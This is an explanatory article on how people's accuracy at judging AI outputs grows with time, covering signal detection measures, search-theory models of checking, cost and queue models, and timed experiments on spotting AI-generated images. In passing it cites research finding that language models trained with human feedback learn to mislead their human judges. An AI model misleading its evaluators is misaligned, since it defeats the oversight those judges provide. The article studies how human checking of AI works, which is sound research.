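# How human accuracy at judging AI outputs grows with judging time

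## How judging accuracy is measured against time

In human evaluation of AI outputs, people decide whether an AI system's output is correct, genuine or better than an alternative. The output may be a paragraph, a picture, a computer program or a full professional report. Decisions take from about a second for a glance at a photograph to several hours for a difficult medical case. People with more time often judge better, but how much better varies greatly by task.

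### Who judges, and what it costs

Much of this judging is used to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same request, the developer trains a second model to predict their choices, and the original model learns to produce answers that the second model rates highly. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and compare answers. For *Llama 2* (2023), a family of chat models, Meta gathered more than a million comparisons. The comparisons got harder as those models improved, and Meta's annotators marked a growing share of pairs as nearly equal or too close to call.

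Judges also grade answers on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. A computer can mark a single-number answer, but a person has to judge a legal memo or a slide deck. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals to rank unlabelled pieces of work, some by AI models and some by human experts, on tasks from 44 occupations. Anyone who uses an AI draft at work also has to decide how long to check it first. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models this decision as trading minutes for a growing chance of finding the error.

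The time spent on each item is the main expense of human judging. A developer who wants 10,000 judgements needs about 170 hours of work at one minute each and about 830 hours at five. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports paying $416 for 5,000 hate-speech labels on TikTok comments, or roughly 19 seconds of paid time per label. Preference judgements in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) averaged just under a minute. Experts took 109 minutes on average to review a single GDPval task, which costs $86 at median wages. *Metric Match* (2026) reports that cancer specialists can cost up to $500 an hour and that some of their labelling tasks take several hours. In the *EnterpriseVal* (2026) protocol for testing AI in businesses, an automated judge scores every output and experts grade only a random subset, because expert time is "the binding constraint".

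### Scoring the judges

A time–accuracy curve plots how often judges are right against the time per item, either the time they were allowed or the time they took. To draw one, researchers need a gold label for every item, which is the answer they treat as correct when scoring the judges. The curve starts at the chance level, the accuracy of guessing, which is 50% with two options and 25% with four. It rises towards a ceiling, the limit on a given kind of judge's accuracy however long they have. Someone with no mathematical training may have a ceiling barely above chance when checking a research proof.

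For over a century, psychologists have studied how the accuracy of split-second choices varies with the time taken. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, traces this work to a 1911 experiment in which Henmon asked people which of two lines was longer and sorted their answers by speed. Psychologists now describe the curve of accuracy against time by when it rises above chance, how steeply it climbs and the level at which it flattens, usually with an exponential formula.

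A single accuracy figure doesn't show which kind of mistake judges make. A false positive is a wrong or fake output that the judge accepts as correct or real. A false alarm here means rejecting a good output. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports both the overall error rate and the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that judges accept. To see why both are necessary, suppose judges check 100 AI answers, 50 correct and 50 wrong, under two time limits.

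| | One minute | Five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 40 | 30 |
| Correct answers rejected (false alarms) | 10 | 20 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 30 | 40 |
| Wrong answers accepted (false positives) | 20 | 10 |
| Overall accuracy | 70% | 70% |

With the four extra minutes, judges accepted half as many wrong answers but rejected twice as many correct ones, a change that the bottom row alone doesn't show. This tradeoff is good if the answers are drug doses, but perhaps poor if they are suggestions for a birthday party.

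The invented judges did not get any better at telling right from wrong, though. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that grew up around radar and hearing tests, separates two things. Discrimination is how well a judge tells good outputs from bad, apart from any general leaning. Response bias is that leaning: a tendency to accept, or to reject, whatever the item. Let H be the share of wrong answers that the judges reject and F the share of correct answers that they reject. Then:

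- discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- response bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. At one minute H is 0.6 and F is 0.2; at five minutes they are 0.8 and 0.4. Both pairs give a d′ of 1.09, but c falls from +0.29 (a lean towards accepting) to −0.29 (an equal lean towards rejecting). The extra time made judges more inclined to reject outputs but no better at telling good ones from bad.

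Biases this large do occur. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), one AI model judging the images answered "AI" for 86.9% of them, so it caught 96.2% of the fakes but recognised only 31.8% of the real photographs. The human judges showed almost no bias, catching 84.7% of the fakes and recognising 85.7% of the real photographs. Discrimination can also change while bias stays the same. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), training raised the analysts' d′ by 0.36 with no clear change in c. Hurrying people who judged news headlines lowered their discrimination but did not change their bias, according to *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*.

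### Three ways to get a curve

Researchers can assign judging time at random. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) showed website visitors a mix of photographs and AI-generated images. From the sixth image on, they randomly assigned each image a display time of 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or no limit. Because the assignment is random, a consistent difference in accuracy between the limits is an effect of the limits. The result applies only to the limits the researchers chose and doesn't show how long judges would take at their own pace.

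Another approach is to run a short and a long pass over the same items. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) used four-option reading questions about articles several thousand words long. Some annotators had 40 seconds with the article and 5 more to choose an answer, while others read the whole article with no time limit. Comparing two passes shows how much accuracy rises on identical questions, often across a much wider range of times than a random draw covers. If the passes also differ in pay and instructions, as these did, the whole rise cannot be attributed to time.

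Other studies let judges set their own pace and record how long they take. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges picked which of two texts a human had written. The fastest quarter of the answers, those under 10.6 seconds, split almost evenly, as guesses would, while slower judges leaned towards one group of writers. Such records show how long people take and whether slow answers differ from fast ones, but they cannot show that the extra time caused the difference, because hard items and careful judges also lead to slower answers.

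### Time allowed and time taken

Allotted time is how long a judge may take to answer, and time used is how long the judge actually takes. The two can differ widely. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), judges had 90 seconds with a long passage, but the median judge answered after 54 to 69 seconds, depending on what help came with the passage. Plotting their accuracy at 90 seconds would overstate the time most of them used. The 90 seconds also excluded time spent reading the question, which judges could do for as long as they liked before starting the clock.

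Some time limits are deliberately loose. For the follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the researchers timed good judges in a pilot, found medians between 56 and 117 seconds for each step, and set the limit at five minutes so that nobody would run short on a difficult question. Other limits were set to fit the budget. *JudgmentBench* (2026) asked legal graders to try to stop at 20 minutes even if they felt they needed longer. Graders for the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a test of AI on freelance projects, had 20 minutes to judge one AI deliverable and 30 to compare two. That was more than enough while the errors were obvious, but the researchers expected graders to need more time as the AI work improved. Wen and colleagues' judges used all of the three minutes allowed for reading questions and about nine of the ten allowed for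 programs.

A deadline also changes behaviour well before it arrives. In *Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans*, 21 people judged which way a cloud of dots was drifting. A 1.4-second deadline, with a heavy penalty for missing it, reduced the median response time from 1.19 seconds to 0.70, half the time allowed, and accuracy from 86.8% to 77.8%. *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* raises the possibility that time limits mainly reduce the time spent on hard items and by the most able test-takers.

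Accuracy can rise with time on one of the two measures and fall on the other. Heitz simulated a task with three deadlines and set accuracy at 50% for the shortest, 70% for the middle one and 90% for the longest. Within any one deadline, slower answers could be more accurate than fast ones, less accurate or no different, depending only on whether the simulated mistakes were quicker or slower than the correct answers.

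Judging time is hard to measure because a browser log doesn't show whether someone is reading or away from the screen. The *PERSONAJUDGE* figures exclude idle pauses longer than 30 seconds, which is sensible but also removes time people spent thinking without using the mouse or keyboard.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Where no gold label exists, researchers often report the rate at which judges agree. OpenAI's contractors in 2022 agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and the GDPval experts 71%. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), paid labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

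Part of any agreement rate is due to chance. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). If judges choose each of two options equally often, chance agreement is 50%, and 73% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.46. The *EnterpriseVal* protocol requires a kappa of at least 0.6 before a measure may count towards a decision.

Correcting agreement for chance still does not make it a measure of accuracy. Two judges whose mistakes are unrelated will agree on about 73% of two-option items whether each is right 84% of the time or 16% of the time. When judges make the same errors, agreement rises but accuracy does not. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) gives a related warning that if the same labellers both train a model and grade it, a good grade shows that the model has learned to fit those labellers, not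 that their judgements capture what matters. Agreement that rises with judging time is therefore weak evidence that accuracy is rising too.

### Where gold labels come from

Some items have a correct answer that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. Kamali and colleagues verified the origin of their real photographs and generated the fakes themselves. Wen and colleagues scored programs by running them against an average of 34 tests per problem, though people wrote the tests.

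For much written work, however, the gold label is itself a slower human judgement. Wen and colleagues say it usually comes from experts, often several together, working without a time limit. In QuALITY, the gold label is the majority vote of the untimed readers and the question's writer, and it differed from the writer's own answer on about 4% of questions. The label also depends on how strict the review is. In *One note in three* (2026), which counted errors in AI-written clinical notes, the share of notes flagged ranged from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changed.

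Gold labels of this kind account for part of the measured rise in accuracy with time. Judges who have as much time as the label-makers tend to reach the same answers, including the same mistakes, which are then scored as correct. If careful readers are misled on 5 questions out of 100, for example, the gold labels for those 5 are wrong. A slow judge who makes the same 5 mistakes scores 100%, while a judge who answers all 100 questions correctly scores 95%.

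The choice of questions can steepen the curve further. Pang and colleagues class a question as hard when most of the 45-second readers got it wrong, as they did on about half of the final set. This definition guarantees that those readers score poorly on the hard questions. Some of their misses were bad luck, so a fresh group given the same 45 seconds would probably do better on those questions. Part of the apparent gain from longer reading would therefore have appeared without any extra time.

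## Models of checking: why returns diminish and where accuracy stops rising

Checking an AI's work is a kind of search. The output may contain an error in an unknown place, and each minute of reading gives the judge some chance of finding it. Recent models of checking therefore use mathematics from search theory, which the US Navy developed during and just after the Second World War.

### The exponential detection law

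Koopman (1956), in *The Theory of Search. II. Target Detection*, applied probability to the act of spotting a target. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) gives a simplified derivation of Koopman's formula for a random search. An aircraft flies a path of length L over an area A. Its crew always spots the target inside a strip of width W centred on the path and never spots it outside the strip. Divide the path into n short pieces. Each piece covers an area of WL/n, so it has a WL/(nA) chance of passing over the target and a 1 − WL/(nA) chance of missing it. If the pieces lie at random relative to one another, the chance that all n of them miss is

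(1 − WL/(nA))ⁿ

As n grows, this approaches e^(−WL/A), where e is about 2.718. The crew's chance of finding the target is 1 minus that.

For checking, minutes take the place of miles. Suppose a draft contains an error and a judge needs κ (kappa) minutes on average to find it. Divide V minutes of checking into n short slices, each with a V/(nκ) chance of success. The same multiplication gives

chance of finding the error within V minutes = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

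If κ is 5, a judge finds 63% of errors within five minutes, 86% within ten and 95% within fifteen. The judge finds 18% of them in the first minute but only 3% in the tenth, because few errors are left by then. Each remaining error is as likely to be found in the tenth minute as it was in the first.

Returns diminish because a random search keeps rechecking places it has already covered. A perfectly systematic search checks each place only once, so the share of targets it finds rises linearly with time. The U.S. Coast Guard's ideal systematic search has found every target by the time a random search has found 63% of them. *A Search Model for Imperfectly Detected Targets* uses these two extremes as bounds on how long people take to find something on a screen.

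Most people read a document in order, but they also look straight at errors without noticing them, which moves them away from the straight line. In one of the U.S. Coast Guard's examples, a searcher has only a 25% chance of noticing the target on each pass. Four orderly passes find it 68% of the time (1 − 0.75⁴ = 0.68), and a random search with the same total effort finds it 63% of the time. When each look is unreliable, searching in order helps little and the exponential law is a fair approximation.

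The exponential form is an assumption, though. In an early criticism, *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (de Guenin, 1961) called it fairly realistic for many military searches but saw definite drawbacks to using it in others. *An Operational Critique of Detection Laws* argues that any such assumption about the real world needs objective evidence. For human judges of AI outputs, that evidence has to come from timed experiments.

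Finding errors translates directly into accuracy. Suppose half of the outputs are wrong, and a judge rejects those in which they find an error and accepts the rest. Accuracy is then 50% plus half the detection rate, so it starts at the chance level and climbs along the same curve. The exponential formulas that psychologists fit to quick choices have the same shape. In *Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure*, people had between 0.7 and 4.2 seconds to respond, and the researchers fitted

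P = c + (1 − c)[1 − e^(−(t − δ)/λ)]

where P is the share of correct answers, c the chance level (50%), t the average response time, δ the delay before accuracy starts to rise, and λ sets how slowly it rises. With no delay, and λ equal to κ, this is the checking curve. The version that *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer* credits to Wickelgren tracks d′ instead and adds a ceiling.

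### How long checking pays

The detection law gives the benefit of another minute but not whether the minute is worth spending. Lijo's *Counting the Bandages*, from October 2026, adds costs, all in minutes of work:

- q is the share of AI drafts that contain an error.
- V is the time a worker spends checking each draft.
- κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there.
- R is the time it takes to repair an error once the worker finds it.
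- c is the time the error costs later if it slips through. It is larger than R.

Lijo assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, that repairs always work, that workers never raise false alarms, and that they choose V in advance. The expected cost of a draft is then

V + q[(1 − e^(−V/κ))R + e^(−V/κ)c]

An extra minute of checking costs one minute. It saves c − R minutes if it turns up an error, and the chance of that is (q/κ)e^(−V/κ), which shrinks as V grows. The worker should stop when the expected saving has fallen to one minute. Solving for V gives the best checking time:

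V* = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and q† is the error rate below which checking doesn't pay at all.

The share of drafts that go out with an error is qe^(−V/κ). At the best checking time, this share equals q† = κ/(c − R), which does not depend on the AI. If the AI is worse, the worker checks for longer, by just enough to bring missed errors down to the same level. A better AI therefore saves time but does not reduce missed errors until its error rate drops below q† and checking stops. Before that point, an employer can reduce missed errors by making errors easier to find, which lowers κ. Missed errors also fall if mistakes have worse consequences, because workers then check for longer.

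In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600 (ten hours), so q† is 5/590, or about 0.85%. The table gives the results for two AI systems and shows what happens if the worker checks for twice as long as the formula recommends.

| | AI wrong 10% of the time | AI wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Best checking time | 12.3 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| Errors found | 92% | 15% |
| Errors missed per 1,000 drafts | 8.5 | 8.5 |
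| Doubled checking time | 24.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Errors found | 99% | 28% |
| Errors missed per 1,000 drafts | 0.7 | 7.2 |

Checking each of the worse AI's drafts for 12.3 minutes takes workers about two and a quarter hours per error found, and each error found saves nearly ten hours. Checking for another 12.3 minutes takes about 26 and a half hours per extra error found, so doubling the checking time would make sense only if a missed error wasted several times more time than Lijo supposes. For the better AI, doubling adds 50 seconds of checking per draft and saves about 46 seconds, so the exact checking time hardly matters.

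An employer also needs evidence before deciding to stop checking an AI's drafts. To be 95% confident that the AI's error rate is below 0.85%, the employer would need to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

The constant rate of missed errors depends on the exponential law. When Lijo tried two other detection curves, the rate changed with the AI's error rate. It also varies slightly if workers stop at the first error they find. They then miss errors in 0.84% of drafts when the AI is wrong 2% of the time, and in 0.60% when it is wrong 30% of the time. Nobody has yet tested whether human checkers behave this way.

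### Trusting the AI too much

Workers choose how long to check based on their estimate of the AI's error rate, which may be wrong. Suppose the AI is wrong 10% of the time but a worker thinks it is wrong 1% of the time. They check each draft for 50 seconds instead of 12.3 minutes and miss 85 errors per 1,000 drafts instead of 8.5. In general, a worker who underestimates the error rate by a factor of m, but still checks a little, loses κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per draft, counting the later losses from missed errors. In this example the loss is 33.5 minutes per draft, even though the worker spends less time checking. A worker who instead thinks the AI is wrong ten times as often as it is loses only 7 minutes per draft.

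Lijo tested this on AI reviewers, so the results are not direct evidence about human judges. A Claude model checked short financial briefs about three companies, and Lijo had planted one wrong figure in some of them. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered every line. Under its instructions, a lookup counted as 3 minutes lost and a missed error as 10 hours lost, so a full check saved time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

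In the main comparison, 30% of drafts were wrong. When Lijo gave the reviewer the true rate, it checked every brief and missed nothing. When Lijo told it that only 3% were wrong, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 briefs, and 9 of the 40 went out with a wrong figure. Using the stated time values, the false belief saved 21 minutes of checking per draft and caused 135 minutes of later trouble. The reviewer corrected every error exposed by a line it opened, so all of the misses came from not looking. A warning to treat the AI's track record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 briefs, the reviewer noted that the 3% figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

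The reviewer also didn't adjust its effort gradually, as it should have under the formula for V*. In 96% of the briefs where Lijo gave the true error rate, the reviewer looked up either nothing or everything. The instructions may have caused this by turning checking into a calculation the model could do, whereas people checking a colleague's AI draft rarely have set penalties for their mistakes.

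When allowed 1, 3 or 9 lookups, the reviewer found 32%, 48% and 100% of the planted errors. An exponential curve fitted these results slightly better than a straight line, but it predicts 62% at three lookups and never quite reaches 100%, even though a search of nine lines can be completed. A person may also be able to finish checking a short list of facts, though not searching an argument for a subtle flaw.

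### How other assumptions change the curve

The table below shows how four other assumptions change the time–accuracy curve. The numbers are illustrative and come from simple formulas, not experiments. They assume that half of the outputs are wrong and that judges accept any output in which they have found no fault.

| Accuracy after: | 1 min | 5 min | 10 min | 20 min | 40 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
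| Basic law, κ = 5 | 59% | 82% | 93% | 99% | 100% |
| The judge can never see 30% of errors | 56% | 72% | 80% | 84% | 85% |
| Half of errors are easy (κ = 1), half hard (κ = 30) | 67% | 79% | 82% | 87% | 93% |
| The judge must first read a source for 8 minutes | 50% | 50% | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| The judge also rejects correct outputs, after 50 minutes on average | 58% | 77% | 84% | 83% | 72% |

**Errors the judge can't see.** A judge who doesn't know that regulators withdrew a drug last year can spend an hour rereading advice to take it without objecting. The U.S. Coast Guard separates detecting an object from recognising it, because a radar operator may see a blip without knowing that it is the lifeboat. Factory inspection research similarly separates searching for possible faults from deciding whether they are faults. *Evaluating the two-component inspection model in a simplified luggage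 search task* (2009) applied a model of this kind to people searching X-rays of bags. Extra time helps the search, but it helps the decision only if the judge has the necessary knowledge or can look it up. In the illustration, accuracy can't pass 85%, and the judge gets most of the way to that limit in ten minutes. Adding a second judge with different knowledge might then improve accuracy more than giving the first judge another hour.

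With a ceiling on accuracy, good checking no longer leaves a constant rate of missed errors, and a better AI does lead to fewer errors in the checked work. With Lijo's costs and 30% of errors invisible, the AI that is wrong 10% of the time would leave about 38 errors per 1,000 drafts, 30 of which no amount of checking would catch. The AI that is wrong 1% of the time would leave 10.

**Easy and hard errors.** A misspelt name takes seconds to spot, but a wrong assumption in a spreadsheet may take half an hour. In the illustration, the judge finds nearly all the easy errors in the first five minutes, and the next 35 minutes add 14 points of accuracy. A researcher who stopped the experiment at ten minutes could easily and wrongly conclude that accuracy stops rising a little above 80%.

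Short experiments also make errors look easier to find than they are. *Search times and probability of detection in time-limited search* (2005) points out that the average time to find a target is shorter when the search has a time limit, because targets that would take longer to find are missed. Under the basic law, if κ is 5 minutes and every judge stops after 5 minutes, the errors they find take 2.1 minutes on average, less than half the true average.

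Someone checking a summary of a long contract can do little until they have read the contract. This reading time corresponds to the delay δ in the psychologists' formula. A judge with five minutes does no better than guessing, and a judge with twenty does almost as well as one with no reading to do. Overhead of this size also means that a judge should either skip checking or spend a substantial amount of time on it. With Lijo's costs and eight minutes of reading, checking isn't worth starting until the AI is wrong about 3.4% of the time, and then the best total time is about 15 minutes. An AI that is wrong 3% of the time would therefore leave 30 errors per 1,000 drafts, because its drafts aren't worth checking, while one that is wrong 4% of the time would leave 8.5 after checking.

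**False alarms.** Judges who look for long enough may start to find faults that aren't there. In the illustration, they reject a wrong output after 5 minutes on average and a correct one after 50. Accuracy peaks at about 85% after 13 minutes, then falls as they reject more correct outputs. The share of wrong outputs they catch keeps rising, so a study that counted only caught errors would show steady improvement. Judges could avoid the decline by confirming each suspected fault before rejecting the output. Lijo's model leaves out false alarms, which would mainly waste repair time in that setting, but when judges are labelling data, every false alarm produces a wrong label.

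### Deadlines and queues

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model workers who choose between doing a task by hand, using the AI and checking its output, and using the AI without checking. Their usual detection curve is 1 − e^(−αs), where s is effort on a scale from 0 to 1 and α is the worker's skill at finding AI errors. This has the same form as Lijo's curve, with αs in place of V/κ. In Lijo's model every minute costs the same. Huang and colleagues generally assume that each step of effort costs more than the last, because workers find obvious errors first and deeper checks may need a fresh calculation or an outside expert. Returns to effort then diminish both because the detection curve flattens and because each further step costs more.

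In their model, a worker who finds an error redoes the task, and the new answer may also be wrong. In their main example, the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%, so even a worker who caught every AI error would finish with 91% of tasks right.

In this model, small differences between workers can lead to very different behaviour. The gain from using the AI is proportional to how much work the worker hands over, so it is best to hand over either all of it or none. A slight improvement in checking skill can therefore lower quality, by moving someone from careful manual work to AI work that they don't yet check well enough. A time limit that rules out both manual work and thorough checking can also lower quality, because workers who are poor at spotting errors then pass on the AI's output unread.

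Huang and colleagues also fitted their curve to data from one clinician reading 38 chest X-ray cases. The AI alone matched the experts' labels on 36.8% of cases, and the clinician with the AI matched them on 39.5%. From this they inferred that the clinician caught 9% of the AI's errors while using 90% of the longest checking time in the data. On the fitted curve, using all of that time would raise the figure to only about 10%. This very flat curve depends on a difference of one case out of 38. The clinician was more accurate without the AI, at 44.7%, but took about 50% longer. The example shows how to fit the model but provides little evidence about how radiologists check.

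Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, consider a team with other work waiting. In Lijo's notation, the chance that an error remains after V minutes of checking is

p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−V/κ)

Here p₀ is the chance of an error before checking, and p∞ is the chance that one remains however long the reviewer looks, so accuracy in this model has a ceiling. (Bartolucci and Vivo use the letter κ for the inverse quantity, the rate at which reviewers find errors.) The model's rule for choosing which drafts to check assumes, for simplicity, that p∞ is zero. Reviewers should then check a draft only if its chance of an error exceeds θκ/K, where K is the loss from a missed error and θ is the price of a minute of the reviewer's time. When θ is 1 and K is c − R, this threshold equals Lijo's q†.

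A queue raises the threshold θ by making each minute more valuable. Suppose the value of a minute doubles in Lijo's example while the later harm from a missed error stays the same. The threshold then doubles from 0.85% to 1.7%, and every remaining check gets shorter by κ ln 2, or 3.5 minutes. The AI that is wrong 10% of the time gets 8.9 minutes of checking instead of 12.3, and twice as many of its errors are missed. The AI that is wrong 1% of the time is no longer checked. A deadline, by contrast, has no effect on a worker who would have finished before it.

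The delay caused by an extra minute of review rises steeply as the team gets busier, because a minute spent on one draft holds up every draft behind it. In Bartolucci and Vivo's equations, this delay is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ)², where ρ is the share of time that reviewers are busy. That factor is 4 for a team that is busy half the time and 100 for one that is busy 90% of the time. When a team is very busy, skimming may be the best use of reviewers' time, so it isn't necessarily a sign of carelessness.

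Busy periods can also bring riskier work, such as unusual accounts at the end of a financial quarter. Bartolucci and Vivo calculated what happens when risky drafts become more common but the number of drafts stays the same. Reviewers went from being busy 50% of the time to 62%, and the threshold for checking a draft rose from an 11% chance of error to 33%. A draft with a 30% chance of being wrong would therefore be checked before the change but not after it.

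## Experiments that set the viewing time for AI-generated images

Pictures suit timed experiments because a website can remove an image after a set number of seconds. The largest such experiment, by Kamali and colleagues, ran on a public website between February and August 2024. In it, 50,444 people made 749,828 judgements about whether a picture was a real photograph or AI-generated. The main set had 149 real photographs and 450 images from Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. All three are diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine it step by step into a picture.

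Before each picture, the site showed visitors a randomly chosen time limit, and the countdown began when they clicked to reveal the picture. The site also showed them whether each answer was right, so some visitors probably improved as they went along.

### Accuracy second by second

These are the results for the main set. The gains per second are calculated from the rounded accuracies.

| Display time | Accuracy on generated images | Gain per added second | Accuracy on real photographs | Generated images judged no better than chance |
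|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 72% | | 72% | 43% |
| 5 seconds | 77% | 1.3 points | 77% | 30% |
| 10 seconds | 80% | 0.6 points | little further change | 25% |
| 20 seconds | 82% | 0.2 points | little further change | 17% |
| No limit | 82% | about zero | little further change | 17% |

Assuming viewers would score 50% without seeing the image, the first second adds 22 points, more than twice as much as all later viewing. The basic detection law doesn't fit this pattern. Under that law, viewers who gained 22 of the 32 available points in one second would be within about a tenth of a point of the ceiling by five seconds, but these viewers were still five points short. After the first second, the remaining gap roughly halved every four seconds. The curve looks more like the mixture of easy and hard errors in the previous section, with viewers recognising many fakes at a glance and finding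 others only by searching.

The later gains came at least partly from viewers getting better at telling real photographs from AI-generated images. Growing suspicion alone would have made them reject more real photographs. Assuming accuracy on real photographs stayed at 77% after five seconds, d′, a measure of how well viewers distinguish the two, rose from 1.17 at one second to 1.48 at five and 1.65 at twenty.

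The plateau on real photographs may occur because they rarely contain anything that proves they are real, whereas a hand with six fingers is strong evidence that a picture is fake. A viewer who finds nothing wrong in five seconds therefore learns little more from finding nothing after twenty. Instruction can still help. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, a 30-minute session for 32 analysts raised accuracy by 14.2 points on real images and 9 points overall.

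Kamali and colleagues describe the images in the table's last column in one place as identified below chance and in another as misclassified at rates consistent with guessing. The second description fits the other results better. The analysis left out images with accuracy above 90%, so if viewers had scored below 50% on 43% of the images, the average could have reached 72% only if accuracy on nearly all the others was close to 90%. Under either description, the share of these images fell by more than half between one second and twenty seconds of viewing.

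Accuracy rose much more than average for some images. Kamali and colleagues show three fakes whose recognition rates rose from 38% to 65%, from 44% to 82%, and from 27% to 70% when viewing time increased from one second to twenty. A majority vote of one-second viewers would have labelled all three as real photographs, however many people voted.

### Faults that take longer to find

The researchers marked up the 218 generated images that people judged with less than 80% accuracy, to see which faults people miss. Anatomical faults include extra fingers and overlong necks. Stylistic faults include waxy skin and lighting like that of a film still. Functional faults are objects that couldn't work or make no sense, such as a guitar with slack strings or a backpack strap that merges into a jacket. Many images had more than one kind of fault.

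Functional faults were the hardest to catch quickly. At one second, accuracy was 55% on images with functional faults, 59% on those with anatomical faults and 60% on those with stylistic faults. At five seconds, it was 60%, 63% and 63%, respectively. Between one second and unlimited time, accuracy rose by 18% for functional faults and by 11% for the other two kinds. Kamali and colleagues don't specify whether these increases are in percentage points or relative to accuracy at one second. Relative increases seem more likely, since they would bring accuracy for all three kinds to between 65% and 67%, close to the averages across all display times.

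Viewers seem to check the people in a picture before the objects. Visitors could leave a comment explaining why an image looked fake, and the researchers used a language model to sort the 34,675 comments. About 61% mentioned anatomy and 21% mentioned functional faults, even though functional faults were more common than anatomical ones in the marked-up images (59% against 51%). Functional faults often appear away from the main subject, and viewers have to know what a tennis racket should look like to notice that one is lopsided.

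Accuracy also varied with the type of scene. Viewers caught 72.7% of generated portraits, 73.4% of candid groups, 76.2% of posed groups and 77.2% of full-length figures. A portrait with a blurred background has few places for a fault to appear, so busy scenes might gain more from longer viewing, but Kamali and colleagues did not break down the scene-type results by display time. The number of places to look also can't be the whole explanation, because people can do poorly on scenes with many objects. In *Discriminability varies across themes of visual scenes in a 2AFC task* (Lee, Kong and colleagues, 2026), 200 people picked the AI image from pairs with matching themes. They did best on food (d′ of 0.96) and worst on indoor scenes (0.50), which usually contain plenty of objects.

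### How the choice of images changes the curve

Kamali and colleagues generated more than 3,000 images and kept 450 that they did not immediately recognise as fake. This selection lowers accuracy most at the shortest viewing times, because it removes the images that viewers would have caught in a second. It also makes the later rise in accuracy look more important than it would be for ordinary AI images.

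The 90% cut-off then removed 68 generated images and 4 real photographs from the analysis. Leaving out the easiest images lowers the whole curve, including its ceiling. For example, if viewers had caught 95% of the 68 generated images, putting them back would raise the final accuracy from 82% to about 84%.

In a second phase, the researchers measured how much the hand-picking mattered. They reran the prompts for 39 of their chosen images at least 11 times each and showed visitors all 482 results. The hand-picked images were harder to detect than 84% of the new ones. The difference was largest for originals that viewers had caught only 30% to 50% of the time; they did 31 points better on new images from the same prompts. For originals they had caught more than 80% of the time, the difference was 4 points.

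With unselected AI images, people would probably be more accurate at short viewing times and gain less from extra time. But people who want to deceive others will also pick their most convincing images, so the published curve may be a fair guide to deliberate fakes made with 2024 tools.

### Searching for the shortest exposure

An older method fixes the accuracy and searches for the viewing time that produces it. *HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) used this method to compare generative adversarial networks (GANs), then the leading image generators. A GAN trains two networks against each other, one making images and the other trying to tell them from real ones.

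In this method, called a staircase, a viewer first sees a face for half a second, followed by four brief flashes of visual noise that prevent an afterimage. The viewer answers "real" or "fake" and learns whether the answer was right. Each correct answer shortens the next exposure and each mistake lengthens it, but it always stays between 100 and 1,000 milliseconds. Over 150 images, the exposure should settle near the shortest time at which the viewer still gets about 75% right.

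That balance point depends on the size of the steps. If a mistake adds 30 milliseconds and a correct answer removes 10, three correct answers cancel one mistake, so the exposure stays level at 75% accuracy. Zhou and colleagues list the steps the other way round, presumably a slip, since those steps would balance at 25% if the exposure changed after every answer. Each viewer completed three runs. The researchers took the most common exposure in each run, then averaged these across runs and across 30 viewers for each generator.

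In an untimed version, 30 other viewers judged 50 real and 50 generated images at their own pace. The score is the share of images they got wrong, so 50% is chance level.

| Generator and image size | Exposure needed | Errors without a time limit |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, small faces | 439 ms | 50.7% |
| ProGAN, small faces | 364 ms | 40.3% |
| StyleGAN, large faces, favouring typical results | 363 ms | 27.6% |
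| StyleGAN, large faces, full variety | 241 ms | 19.0% |
| BEGAN, small faces | about 100 ms | 10.0% |
| WGAN-GP, small faces | about 100 ms | 3.8% |

The two versions rank the generators in the same order but measure different things. ProGAN's small faces and StyleGAN's large ones needed almost identical exposures, yet viewers without a time limit got 40% wrong with ProGAN and 28% wrong with StyleGAN. The time people need to reach a middling accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how accurate they can be with unlimited time.

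The top row is stranger, because if people with unlimited time can only guess, no exposure should get them to 75%, and the staircase should have climbed towards its upper limit. Practice may explain part of the discrepancy, since the timed viewers judged 450 images and were given the correct answer after each, while the untimed viewers judged 100. It seems safer to treat the times in milliseconds as a ranking than as the time a person needs to spot a fake.

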